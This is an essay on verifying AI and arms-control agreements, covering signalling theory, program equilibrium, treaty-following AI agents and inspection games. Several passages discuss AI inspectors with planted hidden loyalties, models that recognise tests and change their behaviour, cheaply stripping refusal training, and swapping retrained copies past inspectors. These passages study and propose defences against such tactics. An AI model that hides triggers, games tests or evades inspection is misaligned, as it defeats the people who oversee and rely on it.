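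In an arms agreement, replacing a broken cryptographic scheme works much better for signatures than for secrets. If someone breaks the scheme that signs a data centre's logs, the parties can adopt another and sign the old records again, as long as they act before anyone forges them. If someone breaks the scheme that protects a warhead design, a rival that saved the encrypted file years earlier can read it, and a new scheme can't make the design secret again. A break of this kind has already been found in Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that a large quantum computer could efficiently break its standard form.

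The bubble detectors avoid this weakness because their flat reading contains no information about the design, so no future algorithm could extract any. Digital verification can get some of the same protection if the encrypted secrets stay in the host's building and only the answers leave.

### Trials that would settle the question

Nuclear states could find out fairly quickly whether the warhead test works. They would need to run it on real warheads and let two teams attack it. One team would try to pass off fakes as real warheads, and the other would try to recover the warhead design from the readings. If both teams failed after years of trying with the full resources of a weapons laboratory, governments would have good reason to rely on the test for declared warheads.

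Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes for AI verification systems, and for similar attacks on those systems. A useful trial would let experts with a state's resources try to hide a large training run in a working data centre, while others tried to steal a model through the monitoring equipment. To test an AI inspector, the organizers could secretly train a hidden loyalty into some copies of it and see whether testers could identify them. If the testers usually failed, rivals should not let such a model read their most valuable secrets.

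Detecting undeclared sites requires different evidence. Before signing an agreement, governments could compare factory records with a physical count of the chips in their own countries to see how many were missing. If tens of thousands were missing, they could be running in a secret data centre, even if every known one were perfectly monitored.

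## Whether a rival's future intentions can be verified

Inspectors can count a rival's missiles, but they cannot check what the rival will do with them in twenty years, because nobody has made that decision yet and some of the people who will make it are still at school. A government that opened all its files could reveal only its present plans. Even perfect monitoring of weapons would therefore leave in place much of the fear that drives the security dilemma. AI might change this if governments handed some future decisions to systems that their rivals could inspect today.

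### What restraint can reveal

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, which are hidden in leaders' minds and can change quickly. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he concludes that great powers have to prepare for the worst and gather as much power as they can.

Two other political scientists, Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser (not the physicist Glaser behind the warhead test), reply that a state can learn a good deal about a rival's motives by watching what it is willing to give up. Restraint is a costly signal, and it is informative when an aggressive state would lose more by it than a peaceful one. Suppose that a peaceful state loses 2 by scrapping a tank army, because it needs the tanks only for defence, and an aggressive state loses 10, because it gives up a chance of conquest. If either would gain 5 by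 earning the rival's trust, only the peaceful state will scrap the tanks. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev's December 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which a government planning to attack the West would hardly have done.

Scrapping tanks fails as a signal of peaceful intentions if an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does. An aggressive state that could exploit a trusting rival later might scrap its tanks too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see this problem in any American attempt to reassure rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but an aggressive one would gain even more from avoiding it, so spending money to look restrained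 would prove little. A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better, such as the loss of assets held in escrow. But those assets have to be worth more than the state could gain by cheating, which might be an enormous amount if AI had shifted power sharply in its favour.

Changes of leader are a problem for both sides of this debate. In standard models of signalling, a state's motives stay fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that real motives shift as officials come and go or change their minds. Suppose a costly signal makes a state 95% sure that its rival's present government is peaceful, and each of the next four governments has a 10% chance of being aggressive. The chance that all five are peaceful is 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or about 62%. Gorbachev's cuts revealed a lot about Gorbachev but nothing about who would govern in Moscow when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Mearsheimer's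 advice has the same problem, since a Western planner who assumed in 1983 that Moscow would always be hostile would have been badly wrong five years later.

Some restraint outlasts the leader who chose it. A successor can abandon a policy quickly but needs years to rebuild a scrapped tank army. A rival reassured by that delay is relying on the state's lack of tanks rather than on anyone's intentions.

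### Programs that read each other

If a government delegated a decision to an AI system, the procedure that would make that decision in twenty years could already exist, and a rival could examine it. But delegation could also make the state's intentions harder to interpret. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the reasons why bargaining could fail to prevent a war between humans and AI. Rivals would have much the same difficulty with a state that relied on a system nobody understood.

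Game theorists have worked out what could happen if the systems were fully readable. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. These payoffs, A's first, are typical:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets one more by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they play only once, both defect and get nothing, although both would prefer 2.

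In the 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other before it moves. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both get 2. A player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Cooperation is now stable in a single round, with no outside enforcer. The promise to cooperate is believable because breaking it would require a different program, and the rival's program would respond to that program by defecting.

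Readable programs make cooperation possible, but the players still have to choose it, because mutual defection is also stable. No program can do better than 0 against one that always defects.

The exact-copy rule is also brittle. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra blank line. Rival states that wrote their own systems would never produce matching code, and each would have to rewrite its system whenever the other fixed a bug.

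One fix is to check what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that defects unless it can find a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the rules of proof are sound, no opponent can exploit this program, because it cooperates only with opponents that are certain to cooperate in return.

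Two copies of this program will cooperate if their search covers long enough proofs, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains for a similar program. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The program is built to cooperate if it finds a proof of P, so it is easy to prove that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem states that a formal system able to prove this can also prove P itself. Both copies can therefore find a proof of P, which leads them to cooperate.

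The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. The first program defects, while the second cooperates and receives a payoff of −1. A state whose system cooperated with rivals unless it could prove they would defect could therefore be exploited, even though the system was designed to punish cheats.

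Another repair is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each is built to cooperate immediately some small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies it.

Neither repair is close to working on real military software. The proof search is so long that Duclaux and colleagues never run it, and instead prove what the programs would do. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an arbitrary program written by an adversary will behave. He recalls an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code, and the top three programs made no use of that code and played at random.

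### When a rival can see only part of the system

Rival states would probably not show each other everything. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a system from outside can allow such a swap, because if the inspectors try only certain situations, a state can submit a system that behaves well in those and differently everywhere else.

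Simulations of populations drawn from eight simple programs covered the range between full and zero visibility. Transparency was measured as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removed. In one version, programs cooperated only if they assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing a suitable partner. Every stable outcome was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of only 50% needed a transparency of 0.14, while those that required certainty needed complete transparency.

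The sharp jump comes from a small set of programs with fixed rules, so 0.48 is not a target for real inspectors. The relation between caution and transparency is more likely to hold outside the simulations. The most cautious players needed to see nearly everything, and governments would presumably demand very high confidence before trusting a rival's system with their survival.

### Experiments with language models

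Language models can read code and plain text without a formal proof, which might avoid some of these difficulties. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But nobody had written these programs to deceive a reader, as a hostile state might.

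Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximize their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Over ten stages, each copy could study its opponent's previous program and write a new one. They used the average scores to calculate which types would spread in a population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative types was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score-maximizers took over.

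These results are weaker evidence for Tennenholtz's idea than they may seem, because players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by punishing past defections, and the models' programs soon relied less on reading their opponents' code. A state that fears a single devastating attack may have no chance to punish it afterward.

Glass tested a single encounter. One player, the dictator, holds 60 units and either splits them equally with the other or keeps them all. Because extra units are worth less and less, keeping everything gains the dictator little and costs the other player a lot. Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English and had Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decide what the dictator's required. It made 81 decisions, one for each possible pairing, with every strategy also meeting itself. These are some of the total scores:

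| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Share only with players who would share with you | 59.1 |
| Share only with cooperators who do not indulge takers | 59.0 |
| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

Two other models judged the same pairings and agreed with Claude on 97.5% and 96.3% of them. A model can therefore recognize the same promise in different words, so plain-language commitments don't fail just because they aren't exact copies.

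When two players who each share only with sharers meet, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge, not to the strategies. So two governments would have to agree on the judge as well as the text.

The second and third strategies in the table also took from each other. Both reward cooperation and punish greed, but they differ in how they treat a player who always shares. One punishes that player for subsidizing takers, and the other punishes anyone who punishes that player. Similarly, two states might build well-meaning systems that still conflict over how to treat a third country.

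Above all, no player in this game could lie, because each document was the player's actual strategy and the judge carried it out exactly. But a state could publish an admirable document and follow a different strategy.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The most concrete proposal for putting commitments into real AI systems comes from Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*. They propose that states use AI agents that generally obey orders but refuse any order that would breach a particular treaty. Suppose a government tells an agent that manages its computing to move chips to a site the inspectors do not know about. Before acting, the agent would work through several steps:

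1. It looks for anything in the order, or in its plan for carrying it out, that might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible ways to read it.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty set up.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the parties agreed to accept.
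5. It goes ahead or refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Part of the case for treaty-following agents is that they would replace a human check that automation removes. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about being prosecuted. An AI agent loyal only to its government would have none of these restraints, which could make treaties less reliable. It might even break a treaty unasked to serve the government's interests, and rivals could not tell whether anybody had ordered it to. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, and machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did.

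AI agents may soon be good enough at law for this. In a 2025 international moot court competition, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, though the judges found their substantive analysis weaker than their organization. A harder problem is that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. In one experiment, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law, but then relied on sources that the method does not allow. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap here, because the proposal assumes that an agent can reflect on the law and decide to refuse.

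Even an AI agent that followed a treaty perfectly would not make its government's intentions peaceful. Most arms treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The agent would respect the notice period and then obey whatever orders came next. It would prevent secret breaches and give the rival some warning. Both are valuable, but the rival still could not tell what the next government would want.

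### Inspecting the system that will decide

An AI system could make a state's future conduct more predictable only if rivals could tell how the system would behave, make sure it stayed in place, and know that people would not overrule it.

Inspectors cannot yet predict how a model will behave in a new situation by reading its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. Nobody can turn those numbers into a short list of rules and check it against a treaty. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on tests, but Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that many current training methods can produce a model that recognizes a test and strategically adjusts its behaviour.

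The inspected system might also not be the one that makes the decision. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Rivals would have to check that nobody had retrained the model since the inspection and that the state had no other capable system. A government could also leave the inspected agent untouched and send the forbidden order to another department's agents. If AI systems help design their successors, each system would have to refuse to build one that lacked the same restraint. Patell and Guest expect that to be extremely difficult, and warn that a restraint nobody can remove might preserve a badly chosen rule.

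Joint training would help with some of these problems. Two states could agree on the data and code, watch the whole training process together, and each keep an identical copy of the result. Neither would then have to work out how a foreign system came to behave as it does, and each could study its own copy for as long as it liked. The jointly designed enforcers that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined would need something like this. But one side's engineers might still hide a trigger that the other side's engineers miss, and joint training cannot stop a government from switching off the finished system.

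Governments' power to override an AI system may be the hardest obstacle to verifying their intentions, because they have good reasons to keep it. If a president can replace the system in an hour, a rival still has to guess what the president will want. But a system that nobody can overrule could cause a disaster by acting on a mistaken reading of the treaty, and the same technology could bind a state to a threat as firmly as to a promise.

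A compromise would be to make an override slow and visible. For example, the system's hardware might accept changes only with digital keys from both states, or only after a public delay of six months. Rivals would then have to verify that the agreed system was still in control, which is difficult but much more like counting missiles than judging intentions. They would learn of a change of intention before it could affect the decisions the system controlled, but they would be no better off than before with regard to anything else the government does.

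### What tests could establish

The technical claims could be tested by having two teams each build a treaty-following agent and let the other team inspect it. The inspectors would predict how the agent would respond to hundreds of orders they had not seen, some of them clear breaches and some borderline. If an agent refused 300 different illegal orders, the inspectors could be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 1% of such orders. That inference fails if the agent can tell a test from a real order, so the organizers would have to mix the tests into months of ordinary work. Even at a 1% failure rate, an agent that received 10,000 illegal orders a year could still commit a hundred breaches.

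A third team should try to defeat the arrangement without changing the agent's visible behaviour. It could swap in a retrained copy or route the forbidden work through a different system. If inspectors with full access to the agent repeatedly missed such changes, rivals would have little reason to treat an inspected agent as a commitment.

Laboratory tests cannot show whether a government will accept a decision it has delegated to an AI agent when doing so seriously harms its interests. The best evidence would come from using such agents first in lower-stakes agreements, such as fishing quotas or export licences, and recording what happened when an agent refused an order a minister badly wanted carried out. If ministers routinely overrode or replaced the agents, nobody should expect a president to defer to one in a nuclear crisis. A long record of accepted refusals would be encouraging, though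 it would come from disputes in which obeying the agent never put a country's survival at risk.

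## How much detection is needed to deter cheating

States that cannot know each other's future intentions can still keep an agreement if each expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Rival states deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats now risks losing the benefits of restraint in every later year. Game theorists call the weight of those later benefits the shadow of the future.

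### The threat of losing the agreement

Suppose a state gets a payoff of 3 (the reward, R) in each year that both sides keep an agreement, and 1 (the punishment, P) in each year that both arm. If it cheats while its rival complies, it gets 5 (the temptation, T) that year. The state weights next year's payoff by δ = 0.9, the following year's by δ² = 0.81, and so on.

Cheating for one year gains the state 5 − 3 = 2. If inspectors catch it, the agreement ends for good, and the state gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year. Today it values that loss at 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), which adds up to 18. If q is the chance that inspectors catch a year's cheating, the expected loss is 18q, and the state should comply as long as 18q is at least 2. A detection rate of about 11% a year is therefore enough. In general, the condition is

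q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

The same rate deters a state that would cheat every year until inspectors caught it, because the gain and the risk are the same each year. This assumes that a year of undetected cheating gives the state no lasting advantage.

Such weak detection works because cheating brings one year's gain and the punishment never stops. The required rate changes quickly with the numbers:

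| Change to the example | Detection needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Mutual arming pays −1 instead of 1 | 6% |
| Cheating pays 10 instead of 5 | 39% |
| Next year counts for 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 43% |
| Next year counts for 0.5 | 100% |
| Cheating pays more than 21 | No rate is enough |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement on AI is more stable the more it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, because each side would then lose more by abandoning it. The lower figure for a more harmful arms race fits this argument.

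Inspectors have to reach the required detection rate for even the easiest way of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater needs to evade only one part of a verification system and will choose the part least likely to catch them. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing a forbidden training run at a declared data centre but a 5% chance of finding a secret one, the system's overall detection rate is about 5%, which is too low to meet even an undemanding requirement.

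In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) assumes that cheating is always detected, but only after a delay. With the payoffs above, an agreement meets his condition if the rival discovers the cheating and responds within about six and a half years. He also found that patience makes agreements easier to enforce but harder to reach. Suppose two states disagree over which of two deals to sign, and the choice is worth a fifth of the most that either could get from any deal. If each also loses a tenth of that maximum every year they go without a deal, they will hold out for two years on average when they discount the future at 10% a year. At 1% a year, they will hold out for twenty years on average, because they care more about the future benefits of better terms.

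### False alarms and forgiveness

Inspectors will sometimes accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. If every accusation ends the agreement, and an honest state has a 1% chance of facing one each year, the agreement will last about 100 years on average, but it has only an even chance of lasting 69 years.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, since complying no longer guarantees that the agreement will survive. A 1% false-alarm rate raises the detection rate needed in the example from 11% to 13%, and a 5% rate raises it to 21%. More sensitive monitoring can therefore be a mistake. Suppose an AI verifier could raise its detection rate from 30% to 60% by reporting fainter signs of cheating, but its false alarms would rise from one every 1,000 years to one every 20. The original setting already deterred cheating, so the change would only shorten the agreement's expected life from 1,000 years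 to 20.

States could instead suspend the agreement for a fixed time and then return to it. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this approach in cartels, which have a similar problem because each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm secretly produced too much, or only that demand fell. In the model, any price below an agreed level sets off a price war of fixed length, after which the firms restrict output again. No firm ever cheats, and all of them can work this out, but the price wars still happen. If the firms excused low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, cheating would become profitable.

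Applied to the arms example with a 1% false-alarm rate, the same reasoning shows what better detection buys:

| Chance of catching a year's cheating | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of years under suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 years | 9% |
| 30% | 5 years | 5% |
| 50% | 3 years | 3% |
| 90% | 2 years | 2% |

Detection rates of 20% and 90% both deter cheating, so the higher rate does not make the states more honest, but it lets them recover from mistakes sooner. They would still need to be able to return to the agreement's terms. Prices can recover in a week, but a state that built 500 warheads during a suspension would have to dismantle them.

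The economists Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti found that the most profitable scheme for a cartel switches between the best and worst outcomes its members can sustain. A blog post, *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), quotes Pearce explaining that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is usually less efficient, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. For an arms agreement, this would mean ignoring weak evidence and reacting very harshly to the strongest. Nuclear powers have more reason than cartel members to hesitate, because their harshest punishments could start a war.

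Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that a clearer signal lets players in games of this kind sustain every outcome that a noisier version of it would, and possibly others. This holds when the players face the same situation every year. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) notes that when the situation changes, clearer public information about the future can shrink the range of outcomes players can sustain. For instance, news that an agreement will soon lose its value weakens today's threat to end it.

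People may also be less forgiving than the players in these models. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which monitoring was a key factor in helping participants collude, but their behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

### Inspectors who choose when to look

Inspectors decide where and when to look, and states decide when to cheat, each trying to guess what the other will do. A fixed detection rate doesn't capture this. Game theorists have studied such situations, called inspection games, since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned some of the first work.

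Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and the checks would be a waste of money, but without any checks nobody would pay. In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine), so that a passenger does equally well by paying or cheating. And 2.5% of passengers cheat (the cost of a check divided by the fine), so that the checks just pay for themselves. If better technology halves the cost of a check, cheating falls to 1.25%. Some cheating remains because inspectors who never caught anyone would stop checking.

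Arms inspectors care more about preventing cheating than about covering their costs, which can make full compliance possible. In Avenhaus's treaty model, a state that gains d by cheating undetected and loses b if caught will comply whenever the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d). In the earlier example, d is 2 and b is 16 (the loss of 18 less the year's gain of 2), so the threshold is again 11%.

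When false alarms do harm, some cheating returns. If a state always complied, inspections could produce only false alarms, so the inspectors would stop, and the state could then cheat safely. Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspectors to commit publicly to a level of checking and stick to it whatever they expect to find. An AI verifier might keep that commitment better than a human agency, whose funders may lose interest after thirty years without a violation, though governments could cut the AI verifier's funding too.

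A fixed quota of inspections gives a state that can count the inspectors' visits another chance to cheat. Suppose inspectors have one visit to use in two months, and a state gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. If the inspectors always visit in the same month, the state cheats in the other. Their best plan is to go in the first month with probability one third. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves the general problem for any number of visits and periods. If the inspectors can commit to their random schedule in advance, the state complies as long as they have visits left, but it can cheat freely once they have used the last one. Cheap continuous monitoring would help because the inspectors would never run out of visits.

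### Detection time and breakout time

A yearly detection rate can greatly overstate the chance of catching a breakout in time, because a breakout may take only a few months. An inspectorate that catches 11% of cheats in a year will catch only about 3% within three months. Detection also has to leave time to agree on the evidence and respond. If a breakout takes twelve months, but detection takes four, agreeing on the evidence five and responding four, the response comes a month late. AI could considerably shorten detection, and perhaps the argument over the evidence, but it might also shorten the breakout.

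The IAEA bases the timing of some inspections on how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates in its safeguards glossary are 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1–3 weeks for pure compounds of either, 1–3 months for spent fuel and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match these estimates. Even if inspectors met that standard, they might not detect the effort until the metal parts were ready, and other states would have only until the weapon was assembled to respond.

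Unpredictable timing lets the same number of inspections deter cheating with a smaller penalty. Avenhaus considers a site that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra check during it, where the state gains more from cheating the longer it goes undetected. If the state can see whether the check has happened yet, inspectors should come halfway through the year, and the penalty has to exceed half of what a full year's cheating would bring. If the timing is random and hidden, a penalty of about 37% of that full-year gain is enough. Both figures assume that the check never misses a violation or raises a false alarm.

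Breakout time can also shrink while everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The countries stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumed after one year of compliance, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would not have changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would therefore find it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but not if it began a year later.

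A shorter breakout time calls for more monitoring, and in Gan's model neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out any agreement. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but the shrinking breakout time depends much less on those payoffs. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop chip growth from shortening the breakout time, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

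Gan's example also shows how little protection is left if deterrence fails. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12 months is enough to deter a breakout. But a follower that miscalculated and tried anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 5% would take about eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

### What would have to stay true for centuries

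Deterrence can work even if nobody cares about the distant future. If each year matters to a government 0.9 times as much as the year before, almost nine-tenths of the threatened loss of 18 falls within the next twenty years. But for an agreement to last a thousand years, every government along the way has to care about its own next two decades, and verification has to be good enough to deter the least patient of them. A government that expects to lose power soon might give each year only 0.5 times the weight of the year before, and even certain detection would barely deter it.

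The payoffs must also stay roughly stable, as Green and Porter assume for their cartel. In the original example, catching 15% of cheating is enough to deter it. A new technology that raised the value of a year's cheating from 5 to 10 would more than double the detection rate needed, and inspectors might not learn of the technology until somebody had used it.

Iklé's point about punishment applies here too. If inspectors catch 40% of cheating and the victim acts on a quarter of their findings, a cheat faces a 10% chance of punishment, which is slightly too low to deter it. The victim has reason to hold back, as the Allies did with Germany in the 1920s, because it also loses 2 a year if the agreement ends. Both sides would gain by forgiving the offence and starting again, and a state that foresees this has little reason to fear being caught.

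The threat to restart an arms race may be least credible when a race would be most dangerous. In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating will resume development only if the power it would regain outweighs the extra cost and the added risk of catastrophe. In one version, a race that restarted at the beginning of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the threat is not credible for the first six months, until safety research has lowered that risk. An AI enforcer that punished automatically would remove doubt about whether the threat would be carried out, but it would also punish states that the verifier had wrongly accused.

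Above all, the victim must still be able to punish cheating. If a state can cheat its way to a lead nobody can challenge, it has no later punishment to fear, so the loss of 18 no longer deters it.

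## When one side could win outright

A state that could cheat its way to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, would be much harder to deter than one that could gain only a year's lead. If it succeeded, it would escape punishment and no longer need its rivals' cooperation.

In the yearly example, keeping the agreement pays 3, mutual arming pays 1, cheating pays 5, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Lasting compliance is therefore worth 30. Suppose now that one undetected year of cheating brings permanent dominance worth 10 a year. The cheat gets 5 this year. If inspectors catch it in time, it then gets 1 a year, worth 9 today. If they don't, it gets 10 a year, worth 90. With q as the chance of detection, the state complies only if

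5 + 9q + 90(1 − q) ≤ 30

which requires q to be at least 80%.

| What an undetected year of cheating brings | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| One year's gain | 11% |
| A one-in-five chance of dominance worth 10 a year | 48% |
| Dominance worth 10 a year | 80% |
| Dominance worth 100 a year | 98% |

Patience no longer helps much either. If each year counted 0.99 times as much as the one before, the ordinary threshold would fall from 11% to 1%, but the 80% threshold would fall only to 78%. A patient state cares more about losing the agreement, but also more about ruling for centuries.

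### Why open growth can lead to war

Perfect detection would not remove the danger, because a state can also pull ahead openly. In 2004 Powell worked out when such a shift makes fighting unavoidable, even between states that know everything about each other, and in 2006 he applied the result to war. In his model, two sides divide a stream of benefits, and nobody can enforce their deals. Either can fight at any time for control of the whole stream, but fighting destroys part of it.

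Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year, or 10 in all. War destroys a tenth of them and the winner takes the remaining 9. State A would win a war today with probability 0.4, so B can expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 from fighting now. To avoid war, A can offer B all of this year's benefits and, in later years, whatever A could not take by force.

- **A large shift.** Next year A's chance of winning rises to 0.8. It could then secure 7.2 by fighting, so it cannot credibly leave B more than 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. A's best offer is 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, and B attacks.
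- **A small shift.** A's chance rises only to 0.5. It could then secure 4.5, which leaves up to 5.5 for B, worth 4.95 today. A's best offer is 5.95, and B keeps the peace.

The two states can find a deal if a sudden shift raises A's chance to no more than about 0.57. Even with the large shift, a permanent 60–40 split would give B 6 and A 4 instead of 5.4 and 3.6, but A would have no reason to keep to it next year. Speed matters as well as size. If A's chance rose to 0.8 in equal steps over eight years, the two states could find a deal each year.

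In general, the states fight if

δM_A′ − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B)

Here δ is the weight on next year, V is the value of the whole stream, M_A and M_B are what each state could secure by fighting now, and M_A′ is what A could secure by fighting next year. The left side measures how fast A's power is growing, and the right side is what war would waste. The left side is 2.88 for the large shift and 0.45 for the small one, and the right side is 1 in both cases.

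### Limiting one's own growth

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not give up some of its future strength. In the example, A could agree to limit its chance of winning to 0.55, perhaps by scrapping ships it was building. It could then offer B about 5.5, slightly more than B expects from war, and still do better than the 3.6 it expects from fighting. Chadefaux proves that if two fully informed states can bargain over power, they never fight, however large the coming shift.

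States have accepted limits on their power before to avoid war. The eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul kept his fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let the German economy grow while giving France early warning of rearmament. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because states quietly avoid growth that they expect to cause a war.

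He also explains why it can fail. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided into smaller steps, so no concession is the right size. Many sources of power also produce wealth, and China might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against others. Leaders can suffer at home for making concessions, as the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi did when somebody tried to assassinate him in 1930 after he signed a naval treaty. The next leader may also abandon the deal.

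Advanced AI has most of these problems. The chips that would help a state design weapons also earn it money, and a limit agreed between the United States and China would leave both weaker against anyone who had not signed. If AI increased military power suddenly, negotiators might find no halfway point to agree on.

A limit also reassures a rival only if the rival can verify that it is being followed. Debs and Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they cannot, the state may try to finish the weapon before they find out, and they may attack on suspicion alone.

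Suppose B receives 0.6 a year in peace, worth 6 in all, but suspects A of secretly preparing the leap to 0.8. That leap would leave B with about 3.1 in all, while attacking now is worth 5.4, so B does better to attack if it puts the chance of a secret project above 21%. If the project would leave B with nothing after this year, the threshold falls to 11%. Even if B's estimates were accurate, about eight in nine attacks launched at that lower threshold would hit a state with no secret project. An AI verifier that could credibly clear an innocent state might therefore prevent a war even if it never caught a guilty one.

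### Why a race might defeat itself

In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They discuss superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task. Racing to build it makes sense if it would give the first state to succeed a decisive military advantage and governments know this. But a rival that knows this has good reason to attack before the leader finishes.

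The leader could escape that danger only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Even a leader that avoided war would have to keep control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower, and stop the few people in charge of it from dominating their own country. If the leader had an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding all of them.

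Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face something like the stag hunt and race only because they fear that others will, so good verification could be enough to stop them. Their conclusion depends on both governments taking the dangers seriously. A leader who put each chance at 95% would expect to succeed about 86% of the time, and might race no matter what the rival did.

They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which is hard to believe when a company uses similar chips for research and for serving customers.

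### Deterrence by sabotage

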